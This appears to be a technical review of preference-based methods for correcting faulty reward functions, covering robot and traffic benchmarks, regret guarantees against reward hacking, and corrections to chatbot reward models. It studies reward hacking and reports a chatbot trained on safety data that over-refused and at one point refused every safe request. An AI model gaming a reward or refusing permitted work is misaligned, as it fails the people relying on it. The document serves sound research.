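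Hu and colleagues instead pick segments at random from the agent's ten most recent runs. In tests with a scripted labeller on six movement tasks and three manipulation tasks, their method needed fewer comparisons than PEBBLE and SURF with ensemble disagreement. It also trains the agent more often on recent experience and cuts each labelled segment into shorter ones, so the choice of pairs accounts for only part of the gain. When they added the changes one at a time, choosing recent segments helped, but matching the full method's results also required the change in training. Taking 20% or 50% of the segments from the whole store of experience worsened results on the movement tasks where they tried it.

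This advice is sensible for a correction too, because errors in the base reward matter only where training leads the agent, and the most recent runs show where that is. But the agents in these tests had no base reward, which can keep an agent repeating one bad behaviour. Its recent runs then contain almost nothing else.

### How the residual method got stuck

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found this problem when they ran their version of the method of Cao and colleagues in the grid world with the tomatoes and the sprinkler. Training went as follows:

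1. The robot learned from the base reward to walk to the sprinkler and stay there. Three of the tomatoes were on its way.
2. The program compared runs of this policy with one another. They differed in how many of the three tomatoes the robot had watered, and the scripted labeller preferred the runs with more.
3. The fit raised the reward for the cells with those tomatoes and for the cells around them.
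4. The next policy had even more reason to stay in that part of the grid, so its runs again showed nothing of the tomatoes in the upper half.

Performance did not improve even after many comparisons. The labeller correctly preferred runs that watered more tomatoes, but no pair contained a run that reached the remaining tomatoes. Changing how pairs are selected cannot compensate for behaviour that is missing from the pool.

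Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that Cao and colleagues' robots avoided this problem because their base rewards led to real progress on the task. This fits the earlier finding that the distance from hand to object was a good base reward.

The paper is inconsistent about which runs were in the pool. The main text describes a pool of runs from the current policy only. According to the appendix, the method matches another baseline except that it learns a correction. That baseline's pool also includes runs of the reference policy. If the reference runs were in the pool, the shared base could explain why they did not help. A robot at the sprinkler collects base reward at every step, so the predicted gap between its run and a reference run is probably large. The copies would then nearly agree on such a pair, and the program would rarely show it to the labeller because it selected pairs by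 ensemble disagreement.

### Comparing the agent with a reference policy

PBRR, the method of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, always pairs a run from the policy trained on the current corrected reward with a run from the reference policy. In each round, the program trains the first policy, records k runs from each policy, and has the labeller compare all k² combinations. A round takes 361 comparisons in the traffic task and the grid world (k = 19), 1,521 in the insulin task (k = 39) and 6,241 in the pandemic task (k = 79). If a person needed one minute per pair, the largest round would take more than 100 hours.

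The rule uses no measure of uncertainty. Training has moved the agent towards the behaviour that the corrected reward scores highest, so the model will often confidently predict that the agent's run is better than the reference run. Rules that select uncertain pairs would skip these comparisons. They are useful because training tends to find behaviour that the reward overrates, so a confident prediction about the agent's own runs is less trustworthy than one about two arbitrary runs.

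Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a task in which the agent chooses once from n actions. The base reward ranks action 1 highest and action n next. Action n is actually the best, and action 2, which the reference policy always takes, is second best. The agent starts with action 1. PBRR has a person compare it with action 2. The person prefers action 2, and fitting to that preference lowers the reward for action 1 below that for action 2. Action n now has the highest corrected reward, so the agent finds the best action after one comparison.

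If the program instead picks two actions at random, the chance that action 1 is one of them is 2/n, so the labeller first judges it after n/2 comparisons on average, or 50 with 100 actions. The paper gives n/2 as the average number of random comparisons needed to show that action 1 is overrated, but this is exact only if action 1 is the worst. The example only requires it to be worse than actions 2 and n. If it is third best of the 100, only two of the 4,950 possible pairs show that it is overrated, and random choice needs 2,475 comparisons on average.

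A rule that selects uncertain pairs also does badly here. Suppose the base reward is 10 for action 1, 8 for action 100, and 2 for each of the other 98 actions. The rule starts with the 4,753 pairs with equal base rewards, none of which includes action 1.

Always including the agent's current choice can account for most of the reduction in comparisons. Suppose that choice is action 1. If it is the worst action, comparing it with any other will reveal a better one, so a random alternative works as well as the reference policy's choice. If it is third best, only two of the other 99 actions beat it, and the program would need to try about 50 random alternatives on average to find one. A good reference policy therefore helps most when the agent's behaviour is poor but most alternatives are worse.

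In experiments by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, replacing the reference policy with a randomly initialised one left performance largely unchanged. They explain that the reference policy needs to cover different states and actions from the agent's, but does not need to perform well. This is plausible in the grid world, where a robot that wanders for 100 steps may well water more tomatoes than one that goes straight to the sprinkler. They conclude that a random policy would be good enough for many tasks. That goes further than the evidence, because the base rewards they tested lead to very bad behaviour, which random actions can easily beat. If the agent's behaviour is merely mediocre, most random runs will be worse, so people will prefer the agent's behaviour and confirm the base reward's mistake.

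Mixing in pairs of the agent's own runs gave less consistent results. When such pairs made up half of each batch, early performance dropped in the grid world and the pandemic task, and later performance dropped in the insulin task. In the pandemic task, however, the mixture eventually did better than the standard rule, possibly because once the agent is much better than the reference policy, it wins nearly every comparison with it, and those answers give little information about which of the agent's own runs is best.

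### A bound on total regret

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also prove a limit on the regret of a longer version of PBRR while it learns. The regret of a round is how far the two compared policies fall short, on average, of the best possible policy. The longer version keeps a list of all the policies that could still be the best given the answers so far. For any two policies, it calculates how uncertain the difference between their expected returns is. It compares the agent with the reference policy only if both are on the list and their uncertainty, multiplied by a constant C₁, is greater than the uncertainty for every other pair on the list. Otherwise it compares the pair on the list with the most uncertain difference.

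If the return of a run is a weighted sum of known features, the answers follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the weights and features stay within known limits, then the total regret over T rounds grows at most in proportion to √T, apart from logarithmic factors. A similar bound holds when the algorithm must learn how the environment responds to actions, but that bound grows with the number of states and actions.

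Up to constants, this is the bound that Pacchiano, Saha and Lee proved in 2023 for a method that always compares the most uncertain pair. The new bound is looser by the factor C₁, and it shows that comparisons with the reference policy, where the rule allows them, weaken the guarantee only to a limited extent. The earlier method has no base reward, so the bound does not show that using one reduces the number of comparisons needed.

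Like the Fisher formula, the bound depends on the weight p(1 − p). It grows roughly in proportion to κ, the reciprocal of the smallest p(1 − p) that the assumed limits allow. If predicted gaps can reach 6, κ is about 405. With the gap of almost 240 from the traffic illustration, κ would have more than 100 digits, making the bound far too large to be useful.

In the four benchmark tasks, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set C₁ to 0 because they had no practical way to keep the list for reward functions represented by neural networks. This setting removes the list, so the program always compares the agent with the reference policy, and the bound no longer applies.

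They tested the longer version on three small, randomly generated problems, each with six states, three actions and 729 possible policies. Over the second half of 50,000 rounds, total regret grew more slowly than √T. They had to make the margin for keeping a policy on the list much narrower than the theory requires, because no policy ever left the list when the margin was too wide. They chose the narrowest margin that kept the best policy on the list in at least 99% of rounds in separate trial runs. The results support the reasoning behind the proof but not the constants in it.

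### A guarantee relative to the reference policy

The earlier guarantee, that PBRR does at least as well as the reference policy once its policy stops changing, covers the rule used in the benchmark tasks, with C₁ at 0. Two consecutive rounds with the same policy are enough. The proof uses another kind of regret, measured for a single run. It adds up how much worse each action was than the best action available at that moment. The argument has four steps:

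1. The trained policy is optimal for the corrected reward, so by that reward its runs have zero regret.
2. By the same reward, no run of the reference policy can have less regret than that.
3. The labeller has already compared every run of the trained policy with every run of the reference policy, and the corrected reward agrees with all the answers. The order in step 2 therefore also holds by the ground-truth reward.
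4. Since no run of the trained policy has more regret than any run of the reference policy, its average regret is no higher either, and its expected return is at least as high.

Each step depends on strong assumptions. The proof requires a labeller who judges by regret and makes no errors, comparisons that cover every possible run, and training that finds the best policy for the corrected reward. The corrected reward must also reproduce every answer, and the penalties on the correction must fade to zero.

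Judging by regret removes the effect of luck. On a highway where other drivers leave gaps at random, a poor policy sometimes gets a higher return on a lucky run than a better policy gets on an unlucky one. If the labeller judged by return, the reference policy could win some comparisons even against the best policy, and the argument would fail.

The benchmark tests do not meet these conditions. Their scripted labeller gives noisy answers based on return, each round includes only 19 to 79 runs from each policy, and training finds good policies but not necessarily the best ones. The theorem therefore covers how PBRR chooses pairs in the tests, but not the answers it receives. It also does not guarantee that the policy will ever stop changing.

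Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, a policy is not reward hacking if it does at least as well as the reference policy. The strength of a guarantee against reward hacking therefore depends on the reference policy. If that policy is a model of ordinary human driving, the guarantee rules out any policy that causes longer journeys than human drivers would. A randomly initialised reference policy ensures only that the trained policy does no worse than random driving.

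## Correction compared with full retraining

### How many comparisons a base reward is worth

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and full retraining estimates the weights from comparisons. Let V be the expected squared error of that estimate, and let D be the squared error of the base reward's weights. V is roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, while D does not depend on it.

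A designer can blend the two, with a share w for the base and 1 − w for the new estimate. If the new estimate is right on average, the blend has an expected squared error of

w² · D + (1 − w)² · V.

The best share is w = V / (V + D), which gives an error of

V · D / (V + D).

One over the blend's error equals 1/V + 1/D. With V = 1, a good base with D = 0.25 lowers the error to 0.2, while a poor one with D = 9 lowers it to 0.9. If V is 100 divided by the number of comparisons, adding the good base reduces the error as much as 400 extra comparisons would, and adding the poor one as much as about 11.

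| Comparisons | Error from scratch | Blend with D = 0.25 | Blend with D = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 4.00 | 0.24 | 2.77 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 0.071 | 0.099 |
| 10,000 | 0.0100 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 |

The advantage is large when comparisons are few and disappears as they accumulate. It also depends on giving the base the right share. A designer who believes that D is 0.25 gives the base a share of 0.8 at V = 1. If D is really 9, the blend's error is 5.8, much worse than ignoring the base. A squared penalty on the correction has a similar effect to the share w, and a designer can make the same mistake when setting its strength.

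The calculation overstates the error left after correcting a base reward like mean speed, because it applies one share to all the weights. Suppose there are ten features, each contributing 0.1 to V, and the base is exactly right about nine of them. Its whole error of 9 comes from ignoring time spent waiting on the ramp. Blending all the weights leaves an error of 0.9, but correcting only the ramp feature leaves about 0.1. Full retraining would need 1,000 comparisons instead of 100 to do as well. This assumes that the fit can identify the wrong feature, which takes some comparisons too.

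Theory supports the link between the number of features and the number of comparisons. *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) analyses an algorithm that learns a complete reward from comparisons. To get within ε of the best possible return, the algorithm needs a number of comparisons proportional to 1/ε², apart from logarithmic factors, so halving ε takes about four times as many. This number doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, but it does grow with the number of features. A correction that involves fewer features than the whole reward should therefore take fewer comparisons to learn.

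Squared error is still an incomplete measure of a base reward's usefulness, which depends on how the base reward relates to the true one. A reversed reward has a very large squared error, yet multiplying it by −1 repairs it completely. In *When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?*, Zhu, De Souza and colleagues (2025) study how proxy feedback relates to the truth in fields such as medicine and law, where expert data are scarce and proxy feedback is cheaper and easier to get. They prove that proxy feedback reduces the amount of data needed to learn the right policy if it meets certain conditions. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so feedback that fails them may still help. The result also concerns feedback from which a policy learns, not a fixed reward function with a learned term added, so it doesn't directly show when a correction reduces the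 number of comparisons needed.

### Tests on four faulty rewards

The most extensive comparison with full retraining comes from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, who tested PBRR on the four tasks described earlier.

| Task | Fault in the base reward | Reference policy | Comparisons in two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Leaves out the political cost of lockdowns | Imitates real government strategies | 12,482 |
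| Insulin | Puts the cost of treatment above health | Imitates a few runs of a tuned controller | 3,042 |
| Traffic | Rewards mean speed | Imitates a few runs of a human driving model | 722 |
| Grid world | Also rewards standing at the sprinkler | Learned in a layout with fewer tomatoes | 722 |

With the pandemic base reward, for example, the agent keeps strict lockdowns in place even when few people are infected.

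They compared PBRR with five other methods:

- Full retraining learns a complete reward with an ensemble of five networks. People compare the pairs on which the networks disagree most, and the pool includes runs of the reference policy.
- Constrained full retraining compares the agent with the reference policy, as PBRR does, and penalises the agent for moving away from that policy.
- The residual method follows Cao and colleagues and learns a correction with the standard loss.
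- The constrained residual method adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.
- Constrained training on the base reward uses the same kind of penalty and no comparisons.

The researchers chose the type and strength of the penalties based on the resulting ground-truth return, an advantage the penalties would not have in practice. The results are on a scale where 0 is the reference policy's return and 1 is the return of an agent trained on the ground-truth reward.

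After two rounds, PBRR did substantially better than every other method in the pandemic, insulin and grid world tasks, and full retraining matched it in the traffic task. By the end, PBRR matched or beat every other method in all four tasks, and its policies did better than the reference policy in each. It was more stable in every task except insulin. Some of the other methods eventually caught up, but their performance rose and fell from round to round, so a designer without the ground-truth reward would not know when to stop.

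These results come from three runs per method. To test their reliability, the researchers added six runs per method and averaged the middle five of the nine. In every task except traffic, PBRR was significantly better than each of the four methods that use comparisons in at least one round. After the first round, none of the four was significantly better than PBRR in any task.

A significant difference in at least one round is weak evidence, because with several methods and many rounds some differences would look significant by chance, and the paper describes no adjustment for this. The stronger evidence is that PBRR's average was at least as high as every other method's in every round from the second onwards. The additional runs were shorter in all tasks except the grid world, so the final results for the other three tasks still depend on three runs each. The paper reports returns as curves,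 which show that PBRR needs fewer comparisons but not exactly how many fewer.

### What accounts for the difference

PBRR differs from full retraining in its base reward, its loss and its choice of pairs, so the comparison doesn't measure the value of the base reward alone. Apart from the base reward, the residual method differs from full retraining only in limiting the correction and in using three networks instead of five. It got stuck at the sprinkler in the grid world, so adding a base reward to the usual procedure was not enough there.

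In the opposite control, PBRR kept its own loss and choice of pairs but used a random network as the base reward, and it failed. At least in the grid world, both the information in the base reward and the way PBRR uses it seem to matter. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that full retraining is probably the better choice when no informative reward is available.

The experiments did not include full retraining with PBRR's pairs and no penalty. Constrained full retraining is the closest comparison, but its penalty can hold the agent back when the reference policy is poor. An attempt to ease this by penalising distance from the previous round's policy instead brought no substantial improvement.

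In the grid world, the base reward also supplies a rule that is hard to learn from comparisons, which is that only the first visit to a tomato earns reward. The 1,800 comparisons used for full retraining included many pairs in which the better run visited more tomatoes, but few that tested this rule. The retrained model rewarded the robot whenever it was in a tomato's cell, so the robot went to one tomato and stayed there. A correction can avoid this failure by leaving the base reward's rule unchanged.

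The researchers also gave full retraining more help with exploration, adding PEBBLE's exploration phase and then a bonus for states whose reward was uncertain. PBRR still had the better start in every task except traffic, where full retraining with the bonus matched it after a single round. The researchers suspect that broad exploration is less useful when most unfamiliar states are bad. For example, many insulin doses harm the patient, and comparisons between harmful treatments provide little information about good treatment.

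The paper doesn't explain why traffic is the exception. The traffic reward may be easy to learn. If a few hundred comparisons are enough to learn that all cars should keep moving, V is already small and the base reward adds little.

Ni and colleagues also compare a correction with methods that learn a complete reward, using answers from a vision-language model. They report that their method learns faster and more successfully on robotic manipulation tasks, averaged over three runs. But it also revises the base reward during training and uses the vision-language model to assess the importance of individual video frames, so the correction is only one possible reason for the improvement.

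### What the comparisons would cost

The methods received less evidence in these tests than the number of answers suggests. The 361 answers in a round of the traffic task cover only 38 runs, whereas 361 independent pairs would require 722.

The difference matters because the same run appears in 19 answers. If a car happens to find an unusually large gap in one run, that luck affects all 19. Suppose we want to estimate how often the agent beats the reference policy, and a single answer has a variance of 0.25. Of this, 0.025 comes from the choice of agent run, 0.025 from the choice of reference run, and 0.20 from everything specific to the pair, including the labeller's inconsistency. The variance of the average is then

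0.05 / 19 + 0.20 / 361 = 0.0032.

With 361 independent pairs it would be 0.25 / 361 = 0.0007. The 361 answers are therefore about as informative as 78 independent ones. Repeating a run averages out the labeller's random errors but adds no new behaviour. In the first round the repetition may be nearly useless. If the agent blocks the ramp in every run and loses every comparison, most of the 361 answers only repeat what the first few showed.

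Human errors may also not average out, because a person who overlooks the queue on the ramp in one run may do so in all 19 comparisons that include that run. The scripted labeller draws each answer separately, so it doesn't repeat mistakes in this way.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used a scripted labeller because they thought collecting enough expert judgments would be too expensive. The table uses illustrative figures of one minute per comparison and a wage of $20 an hour.

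| Task | Comparisons in two rounds | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 722 | 12 | $240 |
| Insulin | 3,042 | 51 | $1,000 |
| Pandemic | 12,482 | 208 | $4,200 |

Most projects could afford the traffic comparisons. The insulin comparisons would need someone who can judge blood sugar control, and at $150 an hour they would cost about $7,600. They would also be hard to judge. A full insulin run has 5,760 steps, which the researchers cut into three parts for comparison. The discount is 1% per step, so if it restarts in each part, the first 460 steps carry 99% of that part's weight. The scripted labeller therefore gives almost no weight to the remaining 1,460 steps, whereas a doctor would probably consider all of them.

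Sorting the runs would take less of people's time than comparing every possible pair. With a standard sorting method, a person who judges consistently could put the 38 traffic runs in order with at most 165 comparisons. For the 158 runs in a pandemic round, 1,009 would be enough instead of 6,241. However, sorting doesn't average over repeated judgments, so an early mistake could put a run in the wrong place.

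The budgets are also larger than the method necessarily requires. Training a new policy after each round takes about 8 million steps in the traffic task, so the researchers chose the round size partly to limit the number of training runs. Smaller rounds might save comparisons but would take more computing.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues don't compare PBRR with an engineer who watches the agent and edits the reward by hand. They expect hand editing to be slow and to require expertise in reinforcement learning, but they describe this as a conjecture. In the pandemic task, a designer who saw lockdowns continue at low infection rates might add a penalty for lockdowns. That could take less work than making 12,482 comparisons, though choosing the size of the penalty could still take several attempts.

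### Smaller budgets on robot tasks

Cao and colleagues tested the effect of having fewer comparisons by cutting the usual batch of 50 to 25, 10 or 5, or by collecting a full batch every 10,000 or 20,000 steps instead of every 5,000.

PEBBLE's success rate fell below 60% both with batches of 5 (500 comparisons in total) and with full batches every 20,000 steps (1,250 comparisons). So the frequency of new answers seems to matter as well as their number. The corrected handwritten and GPT-5 rewards kept success rates of at least 85% on all the reduced schedules. The reward from demonstrations did worse with small batches, which the researchers attribute to its poor guidance in situations the demonstrations did not cover.

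These results agree with the calculation, in which a good base helps most when there are few comparisons. They don't show how much the 500 comparisons contributed, because the handwritten reward did well on most of the manipulation tasks even without a correction.

The researchers also collected comparisons from five volunteers for Window-open, a task where the robot arm pushes a window open. The base reward was the negated distance from the hand to the object. Volunteers watched two animations side by side and chose one with an arrow key. They gave 20 answers every 10,000 steps for the first 200,000 steps, or 400 in total. At the speed of Christiano and colleagues' labellers, this would have taken 20 to 33 minutes.

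Over five runs, the agent with the corrected reward learned faster and succeeded more often than PEBBLE, which performed poorly with so few comparisons. This is the most direct evidence in either paper that the method works with human answers. But to help with difficult pairs, the interface displayed each segment's ground-truth return above its animation, which would be impossible in a real application. The volunteers did not always follow this number, but it probably made their answers more consistent with the ground truth than if they had seen only the behaviour. The study also covers only one task and one base reward, and doesn't include an agent trained on the base reward alone.

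### Results on a physical robot

Cao and colleagues then tested their policies on a physical robot arm with three tasks: reaching a cube, pushing it to a goal, and picking it up and carrying it to a goal. They had trained the policies entirely in simulation, with a scripted labeller. For reaching, the base reward measured distance along a single axis. For the other two tasks, it was the negated distance from hand to cube.

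| Task | Training steps | Comparisons | PEBBLE, success | Corrected reward, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 50,000 | 500 | 33.3% | 45.0% |
| Reach | 100,000 | 1,000 | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Reach | 150,000 | 1,500 | 95.0% | 100.0% |
| Push | 400,000 | 4,000 | 40.0% | 41.6% |
| Push | 600,000 | 6,000 | 50.0% | 70.0% |
| Push | 800,000 | 8,000 | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Pick and carry | 400,000 | 4,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
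| Pick and carry | 600,000 | 6,000 | 0.0% | 85.0% |
| Pick and carry | 800,000 | 8,000 | 0.0% | 95.0% |

The comparison counts are calculated from the stated schedule of 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. Because these counts are large, the robot tests provide little evidence about learning from a small number of comparisons.

For reaching and pushing, the base reward mainly leads to earlier success, and PEBBLE has nearly caught up by the last test. For picking up the cube, training succeeds with the base reward but fails completely without it, probably because the base reward guides the arm to the cube first.

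Cao and colleagues write that each figure averages 100 trials, 20 from each of five training runs. But 100 trials cannot produce a success rate such as 33.3%. Every figure in the table would fit 60 trials, which could mean three training runs instead of five. If so, the final difference for pushing is 57 successes against 54, too small to count as evidence. The difference for picking up the cube is far too large to be explained by the small number of trials, though it still depends on only a few training runs.

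### Fine-tuning compared with correction

The comparison with fine-tuning provides much weaker evidence. The success rate stopped at 20% with fine-tuning and reached 100% with the correction. Cao and colleagues trained the base reward on 50 demonstrations and switched to comparisons after 400,000 steps. The gradient of the loss with respect to the network's weights immediately fell almost to zero, so the reward model practically stopped changing.

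Cao and colleagues attribute the vanishing gradient to the change of loss, because the gradients of the two losses differ in scale and direction, but this doesn't quite explain it. The gradient of the comparison loss can be close to zero either because the model already predicts the recorded answers with confidence or because its output hardly responds to changes in the weights. The second can happen when a network with a bounded output is close to its limit, and they describe the output of this base reward as bounded.

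If that was the cause, standard remedies such as rescaling the output, resetting the last layer or changing the learning rate might have helped. The researchers don't report trying any such remedy or searching for good fine-tuning settings. They write that all methods used the same settings apart from the number of comparisons, but they give the learning rate of the correction as 0.003 in the main text and 0.0003 in the appendix. The 20% figure therefore comes from an apparently untuned procedure, and a carefully tuned version might do better.

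Neither of the two central papers tests all three options on the same comparisons. Cao and colleagues report results for all three on the button task, but from separate experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have no fine-tuning baseline, and most of their base rewards are formulas without weights to train. A fair test would need a network as the base reward and the same tuning effort for each option. It would also have to account for each method training a different agent, whose behaviour then supplies the pairs for people to compare. Using one fixed set of comparisons would make the data equal, but it would remove the benefit of a base reward that leads the agent to more informative behaviour.

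### When to retrain or fine-tune

Full retraining becomes attractive when there are many comparisons. In the earlier calculation, a base model as informative as 400 comparisons reduces the error by only 4% when people have already made 10,000. If the restraints on a correction weaken as data accumulate, it should then do about as well as a fully retrained reward model, and the main advantage of retraining is simplicity. Retraining is also more accurate than a correction when a fixed limit, such as the one from tanh, prevents the correction from repairing a large error.

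Retraining is also the better choice when the base reward is wrong about most behaviour, because the correction is then as complicated as the whole reward. The random network in the grid world is the clearest example. A reversed reward is a better base than a random one, but on Door-unlock it still made learning slower than having no base.

A designer choosing between correction and full retraining should look at how many different kinds of behaviour the base reward misjudges, which requires comparisons between varied runs. The share of comparisons that the base predicts correctly is not a reliable guide. In the first round of the traffic task, for example, mean speed may get every comparison wrong but still be worth keeping as the base, because all the errors concern the same manoeuvre.

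A change in the task can turn a good base reward into a poor one. If the traffic designer also wants fewer sudden stops, mean speed is still useful and a correction can account for the stops. If the automated cars move to a city where they mainly have to avoid pedestrians, little of the old reward applies. Comparisons from the old task may also be out of date, so retraining on all the data would not necessarily help.

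Fine-tuning makes most sense when the base network has learned something useful about its inputs but scores them wrongly. For example, a network trained on camera images may detect where a button is even if it assigns the wrong reward for pressing it. The image experiments of Cao and colleagues support this indirectly, since the handwritten and GPT-5 rewards improved when the agent received the encoder from the demonstration reward. This result also shows that a designer can reuse part of a network without fine-tuning its reward.

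A correction also requires running the base reward at every step, because the agent needs both terms. This takes almost no computing for a formula such as mean speed. If the base were a large model that took a tenth of a second per step, the 8 million steps in one round of the traffic task would add more than nine days of computing, unless several copies ran at once. Fine-tuning avoids a separate correction network but still requires running the large model. Full retraining can replace the large model with a small network. A designer who has learned a good correction could also train a small network to reproduce the corrected reward, which needs no further comparisons but may introduce new errors.

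## Corrections to reward models for language models

A reward model for a chatbot takes a prompt x and a complete answer y and returns a single score. Engineers usually build it from a language model, as Lambert describes. At the last token of the answer (a token is a word or part of one), the language model produces a list of numbers that represents the whole text. A small linear layer called the head turns this list into the score.

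A correction to such a model is a function g(x, y) added to the base reward r₀(x, y). The base reward enters the fit as an offset, as it does for robots, but there is no sum over steps, so changes at different steps cannot cancel out. However, a fixed limit on the correction becomes much tighter. The tanh limit of Cao and colleagues would allow a shift of only 2 between two answers, compared with 100 between two 50-step segments. A comparison also does not show which sentence made an answer worse. Some reward models score each token or reasoning step, and these again have the problem of spreading a correction over steps.

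The base reward for a language model has usually been learned from comparisons too, so its errors tend to be consistent biases, such as favouring long answers. A base reward also helps less here than it does for a robot that starts with an untrained network, because even full retraining starts from a language model that has learned a great deal from text.

### Weighted rules

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, corrected a reward model that OpenAI had trained only on judgments of helpfulness. Its scores did not separate a good refusal of a dangerous request from an answer that complied. They added a weighted sum of features:

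total reward = r₀(x, y) + w₁φ₁(x, y) + … + w_Nφ_N(x, y).

Most features are a grader language model's estimates of the probability that a simple statement about the answer is true, such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user". There are 18 to 23 features, depending on whether the chatbot should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with empathy, and each case has its own weights. An apology can therefore raise the reward for a refusal but lower it for an ordinary answer.

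The comparisons used to fit the weights are synthetic. For each of about 6,700 prompts, a language model wrote four answers of known quality, such as one ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and one answer with forbidden content. The written rules determine how the answers are ranked. The only human labels are the researchers' judgments of 518 answers, which they used to improve the grader's instructions.

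The fit minimises a hinge loss instead of the cross-entropy:

loss for one pair = max(0, 1 + total(worse answer) − total(better answer)).

Suppose the base scores a harmful answer 2 and a polite refusal 1, so the hinge loss is 2. If the rules add 2 to the refusal, it leads by 1, the loss is zero, and the pair stops affecting the weights. The cross-entropy loss would still be 0.31 and would keep pushing the scores apart. The hinge loss removes one cause of unlimited growth, but it still depends on the scale of the base's scores. If typical answers differ by only 0.1 under the base, a required lead of 1 lets the rules outweigh everything else.

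Mu and colleagues compared the result with a reward model trained on additional human safety data, for which annotators had rated four answers to each of the same prompts. The table gives percentages from a blind evaluation by researchers on the team. F1 is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Reward used in training | No unsafe content | No refusal of safe requests | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
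| Helpfulness only | 93.6 | 98.1 | 95.8 |
| With human safety data | 100.0 | 84.7 | 91.7 |
| With weighted rules | 97.3 | 97.0 | 97.1 |

The rules clearly avoided the overcaution that came with the human data, but their lead over the uncorrected reward is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. The full method also first trained the chatbot to imitate the ideal synthetic answers. That step alone improved safety moderately, though less than the full method.

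In the first run with human data, the chatbot refused every safe request in the evaluation, because a refusal ranked low in too few of the comparisons. Mu and colleagues had to fix the dataset before the run shown in the table. Rules make it easy to generate such comparisons on purpose, but they help only where someone can write down what a good answer looks like and the grader can recognise it. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, and the smallest 44%.

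The base reward still helped a little. When Mu and colleagues dropped it for the safety prompts and trained on the rules alone, the model refused safe requests slightly more often.

### Subtracting a bias

Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, correct a reward model with no labels at all. They assume that its score is the sum of a sound score and a bias that depends only on one measurable property, such as length:

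r₀(x, y) = sound score + b(length of y).

The estimate of b is a smooth curve fitted to the scores of many answers against their lengths. At each length, the fit gives more weight to answers of similar length. The correction subtracts this curve from the scores.

Suppose answers of about 500 characters average a reward of 1.0 and answers of about 2,000 characters average 2.5. A long answer scores 2.8 and a short one 1.6. The long answer leads by 1.2, but the difference in length accounts for 1.5, so after the correction the short answer leads by 0.3.

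This is right only if long answers are on average no better than short ones, which Huang and colleagues state as an assumption. If 1.0 of the 1.5 reflects better quality, perhaps because many prompts ask for detailed explanations, the bias is only 0.5 and the long answer should still win by 0.7. We can't tell from the scores which case applies, because both produce the same curve.

A designer could use a few human comparisons to estimate λ, the share of a reward model's length trend to remove. The correction would be −λ · b(length), where b is the curve relating reward to length, and λ would be the only fitted parameter. Let p be the predicted probability that a person prefers the first answer in a pair. If b differs by 1.5 between the two answers in each pair and p(1 − p) is about 0.2, then 100 comparisons would estimate λ with a standard error of about 0.15, provided the base reward is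 otherwise sound.

The correction raised the average score of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better answer. Models with a strong length bias gained the most. Huang and colleagues also trained chatbots on data labeled with the corrected scores, using four combinations of language model and reward model. All four chatbots improved on a measure that adjusts for length.

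*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) later found that correcting a reward model had side effects. It trained the language model Gemma 2 on labels from differently corrected versions of one reward model and counted features of Gemma's answers.

| Labels from | Average length in tokens | Exclamation marks per answer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 1,323 | 0.42 |
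| Uncorrected reward model | 1,538 | 0.50 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 1,194 | 0.66 |
| Correction of Huang and colleagues | 1,446 | 0.62 |
| Changes to individual neurons | 1,511 | 0.49 |

The fixed penalty made answers shorter than before training. With both length corrections, answers also had more exclamation marks, which the reward model evidently favours too. The paper's own method, which changes selected neurons in the reward model, avoided this increase but removed only an eighth of the added length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) treats such shifts as a general problem in which correcting one bias redirects optimisation pressure to others.

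Subtracting the whole trend can also reverse a bias. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) trained language models on a learned score that favoured short answers, and removed different amounts of the length trend. As the correction grew stronger, the change in answer length during training went from −35.2% to −4.2%, +12.8% and +33.6%. The trend curve fitted answers on average, but not correct and incorrect answers separately. After the correction, longer answers still scored lower among correct answers but now scored higher among incorrect ones.

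Other recent methods intervene inside the network. *One Bias After Another* (2026) removes the directions in the reward model's internal representation that correlate with length, so it needs no assumption about how reward varies with length. It separates such simple biases from context-dependent ones, which are harder to isolate. *BiasReducer* (2026) learns internal representations of several named attributes, such as length and confidence, and chooses which to correct for each new dataset without retraining.

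### Corrections for individual users

A reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons can be wrong for a particular person even if it is right on average. Training a new network for each user would take far more comparisons than most people will give. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reduces what the program has to learn about a user to a short list of weights.

They keep an existing reward model frozen and use the 4,096 numbers that it computes for each answer. A linear layer turns these into a few basis scores, R₁ to R_B, which all users share. The reward for user i is

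rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y),

where the weights are at least zero and add up to 1. The program first learns the basis and the weights together from many users. For a new user it freezes the basis and fits only the weights.

This amounts to correcting the average user's reward. If w̄ is the average list of weights, the base reward is the sum of w̄ⱼRⱼ, and the correction for user i is the sum of (wᵢⱼ − w̄ⱼ)Rⱼ. Suppose an answer's basis scores are 2 for detail and −1 for brevity. With average weights of 0.5 each, the base reward is 0.5. For a user with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the reward is 1.4, so the correction is +0.9. Since the weights can't exceed 1, a user's answers to a few comparisons can't make the correction grow without limit. But the program can't represent a taste that no mixture of the basis scores expresses.

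Bose and colleagues measured how often each model predicted new users' choices. The shared head is a single linear layer fitted to all earlier users' comparisons, using the same frozen features.

| Dataset | Labels | Answers per new user | Original model | Shared head | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, chatbot conversations | Human | about 4 | 57.3% | 61.0% | 71.0% |
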